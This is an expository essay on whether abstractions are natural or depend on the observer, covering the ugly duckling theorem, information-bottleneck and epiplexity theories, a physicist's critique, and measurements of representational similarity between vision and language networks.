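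Soto found it circular to call a partition natural because it helps to predict or control other partitions, since someone must already have decided which others matter. Counting all of them doesn't solve this, because for any partition one can construct just as many others that depend on it.

The microstates of a gas can be split into two equal halves by whether the total energy is above some value, or by whether the number of molecules moving upwards is odd or even. The laws of motion are invertible, so each half develops into its own set of microstates a minute later. Both splits therefore predict some future split perfectly, and if every possible split counts equally, odd-or-even is as good as energy. But energy predicts future energy, which people can measure. Odd-or-even predicts a split that has no simple description and that no instrument could detect.

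The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a general result of this kind in the 1960s, the "theorem of the ugly duckling". Take two swans, a duckling and a brick, and let any set of these objects count as a property. There are 2^4 = 16 sets. The two swans have exactly four properties in common, which are being a swan, being a bird, being a swan or a brick, and being one of the four objects. A swan and the brick also have exactly four in common, and so does every other pair. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who gave a similar argument, left out the empty set and so counted 15 properties, but each pair still shares four.)

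In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson illustrates the problem by measuring resemblance as the number of properties two things share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. For the swans this is 4/12, or one third. Every other pair gets the same result, however many objects are added to the world, so by this measure a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie.

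Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's invented word "grue" as examples of a kind of relativity that comes from logic and language. "Grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't favour either word.

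To avoid the absurd conclusion, Blumson proposes weighting the shared properties by how natural or important they are. The choice between the two matters a great deal for the dispute over abstractions, because naturalness would presumably come from the world, while importance may come from the observer. Goodman thought importance shifted with every change of context and interest. The psychologist Douglas Medin and two colleagues pointed out in 1993 that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes are given enough weight.

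The theorem shows that Soto's average over observers needs weights, because an average that counts every possible goal equally favours no abstraction over another. It doesn't determine where the weights should come from.

One weighting that might come from the world is how well a property supports predictions. In the discussion of a related post, Soto said that people's categories start from variables they already notice, such as whether something has two legs. A reader answered that some categories still seem objectively better than others, because past cases are a guide to future ones. If every cow so far has had four legs, the next one probably will too. Every cow so far has also lived before 2100, but that is no reason to expect the same of future cows. A stricter test, from the theory of causal states, is whether a partition predicts its own future. Energy passes this test and odd-or-even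 fails it, regardless of anyone's interests. But seven partitions passed in the example with two light switches, so the test provides only part of the weighting.

### Writing the goal into the formula

Some theories of abstraction supply the rest by including the observer's purpose explicitly. The best known is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. It looks for a summary that takes little memory but retains information about a chosen quantity, called the relevance variable. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, describe how researchers have used it to simplify causal states. The relevance variable is then the future, and the best summary R is the one that minimizes

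I(past; R) − β I(R; future).

Here I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The first term measures how much memory the summary uses, and the second measures how much it helps prediction. The number β sets the weight of prediction relative to memory. At β = 2, for example, one bit of prediction counts as much as two bits of memory.

The earlier example of two light switches, with a lamp that is on when they differ, shows how much depends on the relevance variable. With β = 2, the formula gives the following scores, where lower is better:

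| What the observer records now | To predict the upstairs switch a minute later | To predict the lamp a minute later | To predict both switches a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstairs switch | −0.84 | 1 | −0.84 |
| Lamp | 1 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Both switches | 0.16 | 0.28 | −1.68 |

The house is the same in every column, but the best record differs. The best record also depends on β. If β falls below about 1.09, an exact record of the upstairs switch is no longer worth the memory it takes up, even for someone who wants to predict that switch. The formula supports claim (a) because it gives each observer a definite quantity to minimize, but the observer has to supply both the relevance variable and β.

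Wolpert and colleagues' own theory, state-space compression, covers more of what an observer has to pay for. The problem itself fixes four things:

- how the microstate changes over time
- the observable that someone wants to predict
- a measure of how bad each possible error is
- how much each future moment matters

The scientist then chooses a set of macrostates with rules for how they change, a way of getting from the microstate to the macrostate, and a way of turning the macrostate into a prediction. The best choice minimizes

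K = κ × (computing cost) + α × (prediction error),

where κ and α are weights, and the computing cost includes the cost of making the initial measurement.

The first example is a flock of 1,000 birds, whose positions and velocities take 6,000 numbers to describe. If someone wants to know only where the centre of the flock will be, 15 numbers may be enough: three for the centre, three for the total momentum, and nine for an ellipsoid that roughly fits the flock's shape. Someone tracking one particular bird would need a different summary.

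Their gas example goes further than Soto did. A partition slides along a cylinder at a known speed, with gas on either side, and a scientist wants to predict the pressure and temperature of both gases. The best macrostate is a single number, the position of the partition, because the scientist already knows the cylinder's size and the starting conditions and can calculate everything else from them. The macrostate leaves out pressure even though the scientist wants to predict it. So what is worth tracking also depends on what the observer knew beforehand.

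Wolpert and colleagues criticize earlier theories for leaving out what a summary is for. If macrostates only have to predict their own future, a summary that never changes counts as good, because it predicts itself perfectly. Their framework scores such a summary badly when the observer wants to predict something that varies. They also point out that a slightly larger set of variables may follow simpler rules and so take less computation to update than a smaller set. An observer with plenty of memory and a slow processor could therefore prefer a different description from an observer with little memory and a fast processor.

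The framework leaves some room for agreement between observers. Wolpert and colleagues think that scientists are interested in many quantities, such as temperature, because they take little computation and predict a lot. If so, the world influences what observers want to know, as well as what they can find out. But the framework doesn't specify how to measure the computation required or how heavily to weight it.

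### When a simulation replaces a concept

In 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put computing time at the centre of a theory of what an observer can learn. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is called the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is then the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

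An encryption program can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million binary digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, and would find only 256 bits of randomness in the digits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the program is secure, the digits contain nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure for any observer with a realistic time limit.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and the models kept improving throughout training. Rule 54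 therefore had by far the highest epiplexity, though all three rules are equally short.

In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct approach was better, and estimated epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain level, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues argue that networks without enough computing power to simulate the automaton have to learn about its moving patterns, called gliders, and what happens when they collide, whereas more powerful networks can simply apply the rule 48 times. The experiment measured how much structure the networks learned, so the claim that this structure consisted of gliders is a plausible inference.

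On this account, the concept of a glider is most useful to observers with moderate computing power, because a weak observer can't learn it and a powerful one doesn't need it. Observers therefore don't always become more alike as they become more capable. But Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data. An observer that has to answer many questions quickly may also keep using gliders even if it could run the simulation.

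The networks were given the automaton's entire starting row, so only a lack of computing power kept them from predicting it perfectly. But nobody can measure a gas precisely enough to simulate it for long, so we would still need temperature even with a faster computer. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest where imprecise measurements limit observers.

Epiplexity also depends on how the data are arranged. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games recorded either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. The two versions contain the same information. Networks given the position first predicted the games less accurately but learned more structure. After further training, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

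A learner may need concepts that played no part in producing its data. In an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to solve the crime to predict the name. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this example. They generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and showed a network the table with some parts missing. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the sequence never had to do. This result complicates theories that say learners recover the concepts that generated their data.

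*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to markets and adds that how much a model can learn from data depends on what it already knows. A risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises, even a deterministic one. But if the model also receives the simulator's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn.

Epiplexity thus depends on the observer but is not a matter of opinion, much as the entropy of mixing depends on which pistons a chemist has. It is a weaker guide to which concepts an observer should have, because it measures only the amount of structure, and two programs of the same length could describe the same data in different terms.

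### Scale and reduction in physics

In February 2026 Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, published an essay arguing that physics itself gives little support to the idea of a single set of natural concepts. Stakenborg accepts the theorems about natural latents but disputes that the important features of the world generally meet their conditions. Stakenborg also accepts that neural networks are becoming more alike, but disputes that they are converging on reality rather than on the world as people record it.

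One argument is that theories at different scales don't fit together neatly. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that a higher-level theory should follow logically from a lower-level one, given "bridge laws" that translate between their vocabularies. Stakenborg thinks that Wentworth's natural latents do the same job as bridge laws and face the same difficulties. Strict derivation fails even in simple cases. Under Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory their acceleration increases as they approach the Earth.

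In Newton's theory, acceleration changes by only about 0.003% over a fall of 100 metres, so a learner using either his theory or Galileo's would track the same heights, speeds and times. Concepts can therefore survive a change of theory even when one theory can't be derived exactly from the other. But Stakenborg's point does expose a gap in the mathematics, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires two learners to make identical predictions about what they both observe, and Galileo's and Newton's predictions differ slightly.

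Stakenborg also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. Light can have a temperature, just as a gas can, so temperature can't simply be the average energy of moving molecules. But this seems to count in favour of temperature as a natural concept. The air in a hot oven, its walls and the radiation inside it all settle at the same temperature, and any one of them is enough to work it out. Temperature therefore has the redundancy that a natural latent requires, even across very different physical systems.

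A similar reply applies to the argument that thermodynamics depends on assuming that the early universe had extremely low entropy. This dependence means that the gas alone doesn't explain its behaviour, but it doesn't make thermodynamics relative to an observer, because every observer in the universe has the same past.

Stakenborg's better example is light. Physicists can usually treat it as rays, but where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a sunlit swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Up close, these lines have fine fringes, which physicists explain by combining ideas from ray and wave theory. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that such regions where two theories meet need concepts of their own. Stakenborg infers that a learner can't get from the concepts of one scale to those of another by gradual adjustment, and that physics may always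 remain a patchwork.

A patchwork is compatible with Wentworth's common stock of abstractions, because anyone, human or not, who studies the bright lines closely enough will need the fringes. But the patchwork counts against (b), because observers who work at different scales will need different concepts, and no single set is best for all of them.

Stakenborg's other main argument is that people gather data at a human scale. Every measurement is a physical interaction, and people build their instruments around their own senses and theories. Cameras, for example, record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find interesting, so networks trained on the images learn about dogs and chairs. Networks trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on the large-scale structure of the universe might learn concepts that have no human counterpart. Stakenborg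 thinks that even all the available datasets combined would show only the world as people measure it.

Wentworth's answer to Soto applies here too, since people have already built instruments that reach far beyond their senses. Those instruments embody human theories, but their results can still contradict those theories. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900 because measurements of thermal radiation didn't match the predictions of classical physics. Observers can therefore escape some of the limits of their original viewpoint. Whether today's networks have done so is a separate question, and Stakenborg's argument about it is hard to answer. If two networks both learn from human photographs and human writing, we can't tell from their agreement whether they have found the structure of the world or the habits of the people who recorded it.

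A reader of the essay replied with an experiment on networks that learn which things tend to occur close together in time. A network that could memorize its texts learned nothing that carried over to new ones, but when the collection was too large to memorize, the same design learned concepts that sensibly sorted novels it had never seen. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal. The method also worked on gene activity data, where it raised a score from 0.53 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These results suggest that limited memory leads a learner to form abstractions, and that networks can learn more than the habits of human writers. They don't show that a network trained on novels and one trained on genes share any concepts.

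If Stakenborg is right, networks trained on data from other scales or other kinds of instrument should form concepts that diverge from human ones, even when both describe the same objects. If Wentworth is right, the two sets of concepts should still have in common whatever can be inferred from many separate parts of those objects.

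## Similarity measurements across vision and language models

Stakenborg's worry about human-made data is partly about what networks have learned, some of which researchers can measure directly. Since 2024, several groups have checked whether networks trained only on pictures and networks trained only on text place the same things close together. These comparisons provide much of the evidence for claim (c), that actual learners converge on the same abstractions, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers count as similar.

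### Comparing two networks on the same inputs

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, but two networks' lists can't be compared number by number. One list may have 768 entries and the other 4,096, and even networks of the same design can store the same information along different axes. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model pictures and the language model the captions of those pictures.

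Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares lists of neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k other inputs closest to it in the first network, and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. Then

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score is 1 if every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, and 0 if no input has any of these neighbours in common between the two. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, which is closest, or how the inputs outside the k nearest are arranged.

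Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities among all the inputs. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each number in the first network's representation, with each column's average subtracted. Let Y be the same kind of table for the second network. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is high if pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by the same number, makes no difference. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most, so it largely ignores fine distinctions.

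The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that three very simple networks represent each of eight things by a single number:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | cat | dog | horse | cow | car | van | train | tram |
| Network 2 | cat | horse | dog | cow | car | train | van | tram |
| Network 3 | cat | dog | car | van | horse | cow | train | tram |

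Networks 1 and 2 both separate animals from vehicles, but no item has the same nearest neighbour in both. Their CKA is 0.98 and their mKNN with k = 1 is 0. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in Networks 1 and 3, but Network 3 mixes animals with vehicles. Their mKNN is 1 and their CKA is 0.09.

The mKNN score also depends on k. With k = 3, Networks 1 and 2 get a perfect score of 1, because each animal's three nearest neighbours are the other three animals. Increasing k shifts the comparison from fine distinctions to broad categories.

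### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training methods and training images. They counted how many of 19 visual tasks each network could solve, meaning it reached at least 80% of the best network's performance. They then computed mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. The networks that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations. However, some of the 78 had learned from synthetic images, so the weaker networks may have differed from the stronger ones in their training data as well as their ability.

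Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models. The vision networks included DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to the vision networks and the captions to the language models. They then compared every layer of each vision network with every layer of each language model, and kept the highest score for each pair of networks. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. CLIP matched the language models best, as expected from its training, but matched them less well after further training to classify pictures.

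The highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the networks. They had also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred mKNN, which compares only nearest neighbours, because it may not matter whether two networks agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

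Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. The first reason comes closest to claim (b), that the best abstraction is the same for all observers, because it implies that a representation good for enough tasks is nearly unique. But people choose the tasks, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might have little in common.

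They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose that a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At its best, such a network makes the inner product of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, then any two pictures occur together with the same probability as the two corresponding sentences. A network trained only on pictures will then learn the same similarities as a network trained only on sentences.

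Colours provide a partial test. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours occur together in a set of small photographs and compared the result with language models' representations of colours. Both roughly matched the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The assumption that observations match events perfectly is unrealistic, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also points out. Most captions leave out nearly everything in the picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues concede this and suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Their finding that more detailed captions raised the similarity scores supports this.

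### How much similarity comes from chance

A similarity score is hard to interpret unless we know what score two unrelated networks would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and two colleagues show that for some measures this chance level rises with network size.

If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's ten neighbours in the first network has a probability of 10/1,023 of being among its ten neighbours in the second. The expected mKNN score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. This doesn't depend on how many numbers each network uses to represent an input.

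CKA behaves differently. Suppose that each network produces d numbers of pure Gaussian noise for every input, with a variance of 1. Dividing XᵀY by n gives the sample correlation between each number in the first network and each number in the second. The true correlations are all zero, but with n inputs the square of each sample correlation is about 1/n on average. There are d² of them, so the numerator of CKA is about d²/n. In the denominator, XᵀX/n has d diagonal entries close to 1 as well as about d² chance correlations, so the sum of its squared entries is about d + d²/n. The same is true of Y. Therefore

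CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks get a CKA of about 0.2 if each representation has 256 numbers, 0.5 if it has 1,024 and 0.8 if it has 4,096. The numbers in a real representation are correlated, which lowers these chance scores but doesn't bring them to zero. More capable language models tend to have wider representations, so they can get a higher CKA with a vision network than less capable models do, even if they have no more in common with it.

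The same problem affects networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian representations with a fixed true similarity, CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

A separate problem is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest similarity score is more likely to be high by chance. Comparing every layer of a 24-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer one gives 768 scores. In a simulation using only noise, the highest CKA score rose steadily as the number of layers in each network increased from 2 to 128.

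Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They assign the captions to the pictures at random, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again record the highest score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this 500 times shows what scores arise by chance for these particular networks. They take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and convert the real score s into

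calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

They applied this to the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, with 12 language models and 17 vision networks, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
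|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry of their representations. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The claim that the trend in CKA "largely disappears" fits the second row of the table better than the first, where the correlation is 0.45.

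Calibration weakened the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. This also limits Landau and Keren's suggestion that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, which become more common as networks grow. Shuffling breaks the link between pictures and captions without changing either network's representations, so these accidental matches should raise the shuffled scores too.

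### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local, since it considers only the nearest inputs, and it ignores distances. CKA covers all the inputs and depends on how similar they are. The contrast in Gröger and colleagues' results could therefore come from either difference.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure that covers all the inputs but does not compare distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or indirectly, with the smallest total length. For 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For unrelated networks, the score would be about 2/n, where n is the number of inputs, or 0.002 here.

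Neighbour overlap and tree overlap were both above chance for all 204 pairs of networks, and both generally rose with capability after calibration. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then asked for agreement on distances too. They kept the same neighbours and links, but gave less weight to those whose lengths differed between the networks. If a link is r times as long in one network as in the other, after adjusting for the overall scale of each representation, its weight is r^(−1/τ). (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold used in calibration.) A smaller τ is stricter:

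| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test of distance | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 6% |

Some drop in the scores was inevitable because the formula penalizes any mismatch. The link between the scores and capability also weakened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. More capable networks agree more about which inputs belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those inputs are. Local and global agreement fell at nearly the same rate and differed noticeably only under the strictest tests. You et al. found the same pattern with videos and text.

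You and colleagues take this as evidence that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links are therefore local, so the tree will partly resemble the neighbour lists. In the example of eight animals and vehicles, Networks 1 and 3 share four of their seven links even though Network 3 mixes the two groups. The result on distances doesn't have this weakness, since it appears in both measures.

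### An explanation from shared attributes

One explanation for this pattern comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a thing by adding up directions that stand for its attributes. In their model, the representation of an input x is

f(x) = Σ m_a(x) v_a + noise,

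where the sum covers the few attributes that x has. The direction v_a stands for attribute a, and the weight m_a(x) reflects how much the attribute matters for x. The attributes of x are the same for every network, but the directions, weights and noise depend on the network's design and training.

Suppose that a cat and a dog share three of their four attributes, while a cat and a shark share only one, being an animal. If the directions representing the attributes are at right angles and there is no noise, the similarity of two things is the sum of the squared weights of the attributes they share. A network that weights all attributes equally gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.75, and cat and shark 0.25. Another network, which puts 70% of the squared weight on being an animal and 10% on each of the others, gives 0.9 and 0.7. Both networks place the cat closer to the dog than to the shark,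 but their similarity values are quite different.

Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly at right angles, an input's neighbours are roughly the inputs that share enough attributes with it. Networks that encode the same attributes will therefore give an input the same neighbours, even if their weights produce different distances.

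They tested three consequences of the model:

- If shared attributes cause the agreement, isolating them should increase it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express each representation as a small number of active features (in one case 128 out of 16,384). The resulting features often matched better between pictures and text than the original representations did.
- If each network adds a bias of its own, removing it should help. Subtracting each network's average representation and rescaling consistently increased the match.
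- If noise comes from a lack of training data, networks should agree more about common things. Language models and other text networks did agree more about frequent words than rare ones, and the loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would be.

The account fits the difference between neighbours and distances well. It doesn't explain why the networks have the same attributes, because the model assumes they do. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly attributes agreement on distances to the training procedure, using a theorem about linear autoencoders, which are among the simplest networks.

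Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of why wider networks have a higher CKA. They argue that real representations are far from random noise, and that a wider representation has room for attribute directions that interfere less with each other, which would make networks genuinely more alike. But the shuffling test uses the networks' actual representations, not simulated noise. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision networks that differed only in width, the threshold from shuffling still rose with width, with a correlation of 0.88. Greater width therefore raises the chance level, though it may also make networks genuinely more alike.

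### Larger collections and newer models

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. A photograph of a red sports car might have a lorry among its neighbours because the collection has no better match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

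For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the larger collection, a vision network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with a caption about the same make of car. Many of the remaining agreements involved near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models stayed much higher in the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62.

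When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection's size, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same. Among a million pictures, the trend with capability vanished at k = 10 but returned when k covered 1% of the collection. Pictures and text therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions, as Networks 1 and 2 do in the example. The agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is "local" only relative to a small collection.

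Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions are too short to support fine distinctions. They had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language networks, but the gain stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the rank correlation between the two networks' distances was only 51–58% of the level that two vision networks reach with each other, whereas CKA was at 83–92%. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine order within a category, so the text did contain a consistent order, but it differed from the order in the vision networks.

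Most of the agreement lay in a few broad contrasts. The rank correlation between pictures and text was 0.75 using only the three strongest directions of each representation, and 0.55 using all of them. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Koepke and colleagues use his term to suggest that vision networks and language models have overlapping *Umwelten* rather than a single shared picture of reality. Even a 500-word description leaves out much of a photograph, though, so missing information may account for part of the gap.

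Koepke and colleagues also loosened the pairing between pictures and text, since a real picture can have many good captions and one caption can fit many pictures. When they used 11 captions for each picture, or 12 pictures for each caption, mKNN fell. They regard this mainly as a flaw in the measure, because a version that adjusted for the number of matches stayed stable. The fall therefore isn't evidence that the networks disagree, but it does show that the usual scores depend on an artificial one-to-one pairing.

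Koepke and colleagues also used the original 1,024 pictures to check whether the original trend had continued across 55 language models, including many newer ones. The newer models partly followed the trend when capability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense. When it was measured by science questions, general knowledge, logic or arithmetic, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average alignment for every model.

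The correlation between alignment and a language model's capability may depend partly on the captions used. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a newer vision network, DINOv3, on several sets of captions. On the short and often noisy Wikipedia captions, alignment had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a general-knowledge exam. On careful descriptions that people had written for the DOCCI collection, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after an AI model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Alignment on the DOCCI descriptions had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on mathematical word problems. Alignment therefore seems to track knowledge of the kinds of things that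 appear in pictures more than general capability.

Herbst and colleagues also help answer the question Huh and colleagues left open about low scores. With better captions, the mKNN between separately trained vision and language networks was above 0.3, higher than between CLIP's picture and text representations, even though CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. The practical maximum also appears to be well below 1, since even two networks of the same kind typically scored about 0.5. Much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 therefore came from poor captions and a measure that rarely gets near 1, but some real difference between pictures and text remained.

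The match was strongest in the later layers, though never in the final one. On the Wikipedia captions, about 100 dimensions preserved most of the match, although the language models' representations had between 1,536 and 5,120. This fits the idea that a network keeps a fairly small amount of information about a scene's contents alongside much more that is specific to pictures or text.

Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pictures with k = 10, so their results concern broad categories and don't conflict with the lack of finer agreement in larger collections. The newest of their 21 language models date from 2025. Such comparisons require a network's internal activations, which outside researchers don't have for the strongest commercial systems, so it is unclear whether the trend extends to them.

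### What shared data can explain

These measurements support a limited version of claim (c). Two networks that both group pictures or descriptions of dogs together, and apart from lorries, share at least part of an abstraction. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text share such groupings far more often than chance, and more capable language models generally share more of them. But the networks organize the dogs differently and agree much less on distances, so the measurements support shared broad categories, which is much less than a shared model of reality.

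The measurements also show only how similar representations are, not how networks use them. Two networks can represent the same items as neighbours without relying on those similarities in the same way, and only experiments that change a representation can test for this difference. Matching neighbours do not establish what a representation is about, either.

Some of the agreement may come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (CKA of 0.864) than after it (0.612), and attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and data. Chance levels and differences in width complicate any comparison of raw CKA scores, but untrained networks of similar design can also be alike because they transform the same text in similar ways. Design is a weaker explanation for agreement between vision and language models,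 because untrained networks have no obvious way to match a photograph of a dog with the word "dog". Training must therefore account for most of that agreement.

Training provides data, which again raises Stakenborg's objection that people made nearly all of it. People also made the test data, since the captions record what somebody found worth mentioning in a picture. Koepke and colleagues say that they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement at the level of categories.

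Huh and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen. Suppose an automatic camera takes 10,000 pictures of a beach at random moments. A dog appears in 1,000 of them, a sunset in 1,000, and both in 100. Dogs and sunsets are then statistically independent, because they appear together in 1/100 of the pictures, exactly as often as expected by chance (1/10 × 1/10). Their pointwise mutual information is therefore zero.

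Now suppose people like pictures of dogs at sunset, so they publish all 100 of those but only a tenth of the rest. The published collection has 1,090 pictures, of which 190 show a dog, 190 show a sunset and 100 show both. Dogs and sunsets now appear together three times as often as they would by chance. If people also write accurate captions, the captions will have the same statistics. A vision network trained on the pictures and a language model trained on the captions would then agree perfectly that dogs and sunsets go together, but the photographers created that pattern by choosing which pictures to publish.

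In this example the networks converge on a shared statistical model, as Huh and colleagues predict, but it is a model of the published pictures, not of the beach. More precise similarity measurements would not reveal the difference, and more capable networks would not either, because they would learn the photographers' pattern more accurately.

Bangachev and colleagues' finding about frequent words raises a related problem, because how often a word appears in writing depends on what people like to discuss as well as on how common the thing is. Dragons, for example, appear in far more stories than most species of beetle. If networks agree most about what people mention most, human interests affect both which categories networks share and how closely they agree on them.

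Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that people don't choose their categories arbitrarily. Dogs resemble each other more than they resemble lorries, even if photographers prefer to photograph them at sunset. DINOv2 also learned without captions or category labels, so it is unlikely that networks agree only because of how people labelled the data. Much of the broad agreement plausibly reflects real regularities that people noticed too.

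However, claim (b) is about all observers, and these networks differ much less than observers could. They learn from similar human-made data, most by predicting or matching parts of it. Such networks should agree if (b) is true, but also if (b) is false and observers with similar data and aims form similar abstractions. The measurements therefore can't favour (b) over the weaker view that the best abstraction depends on the observer.

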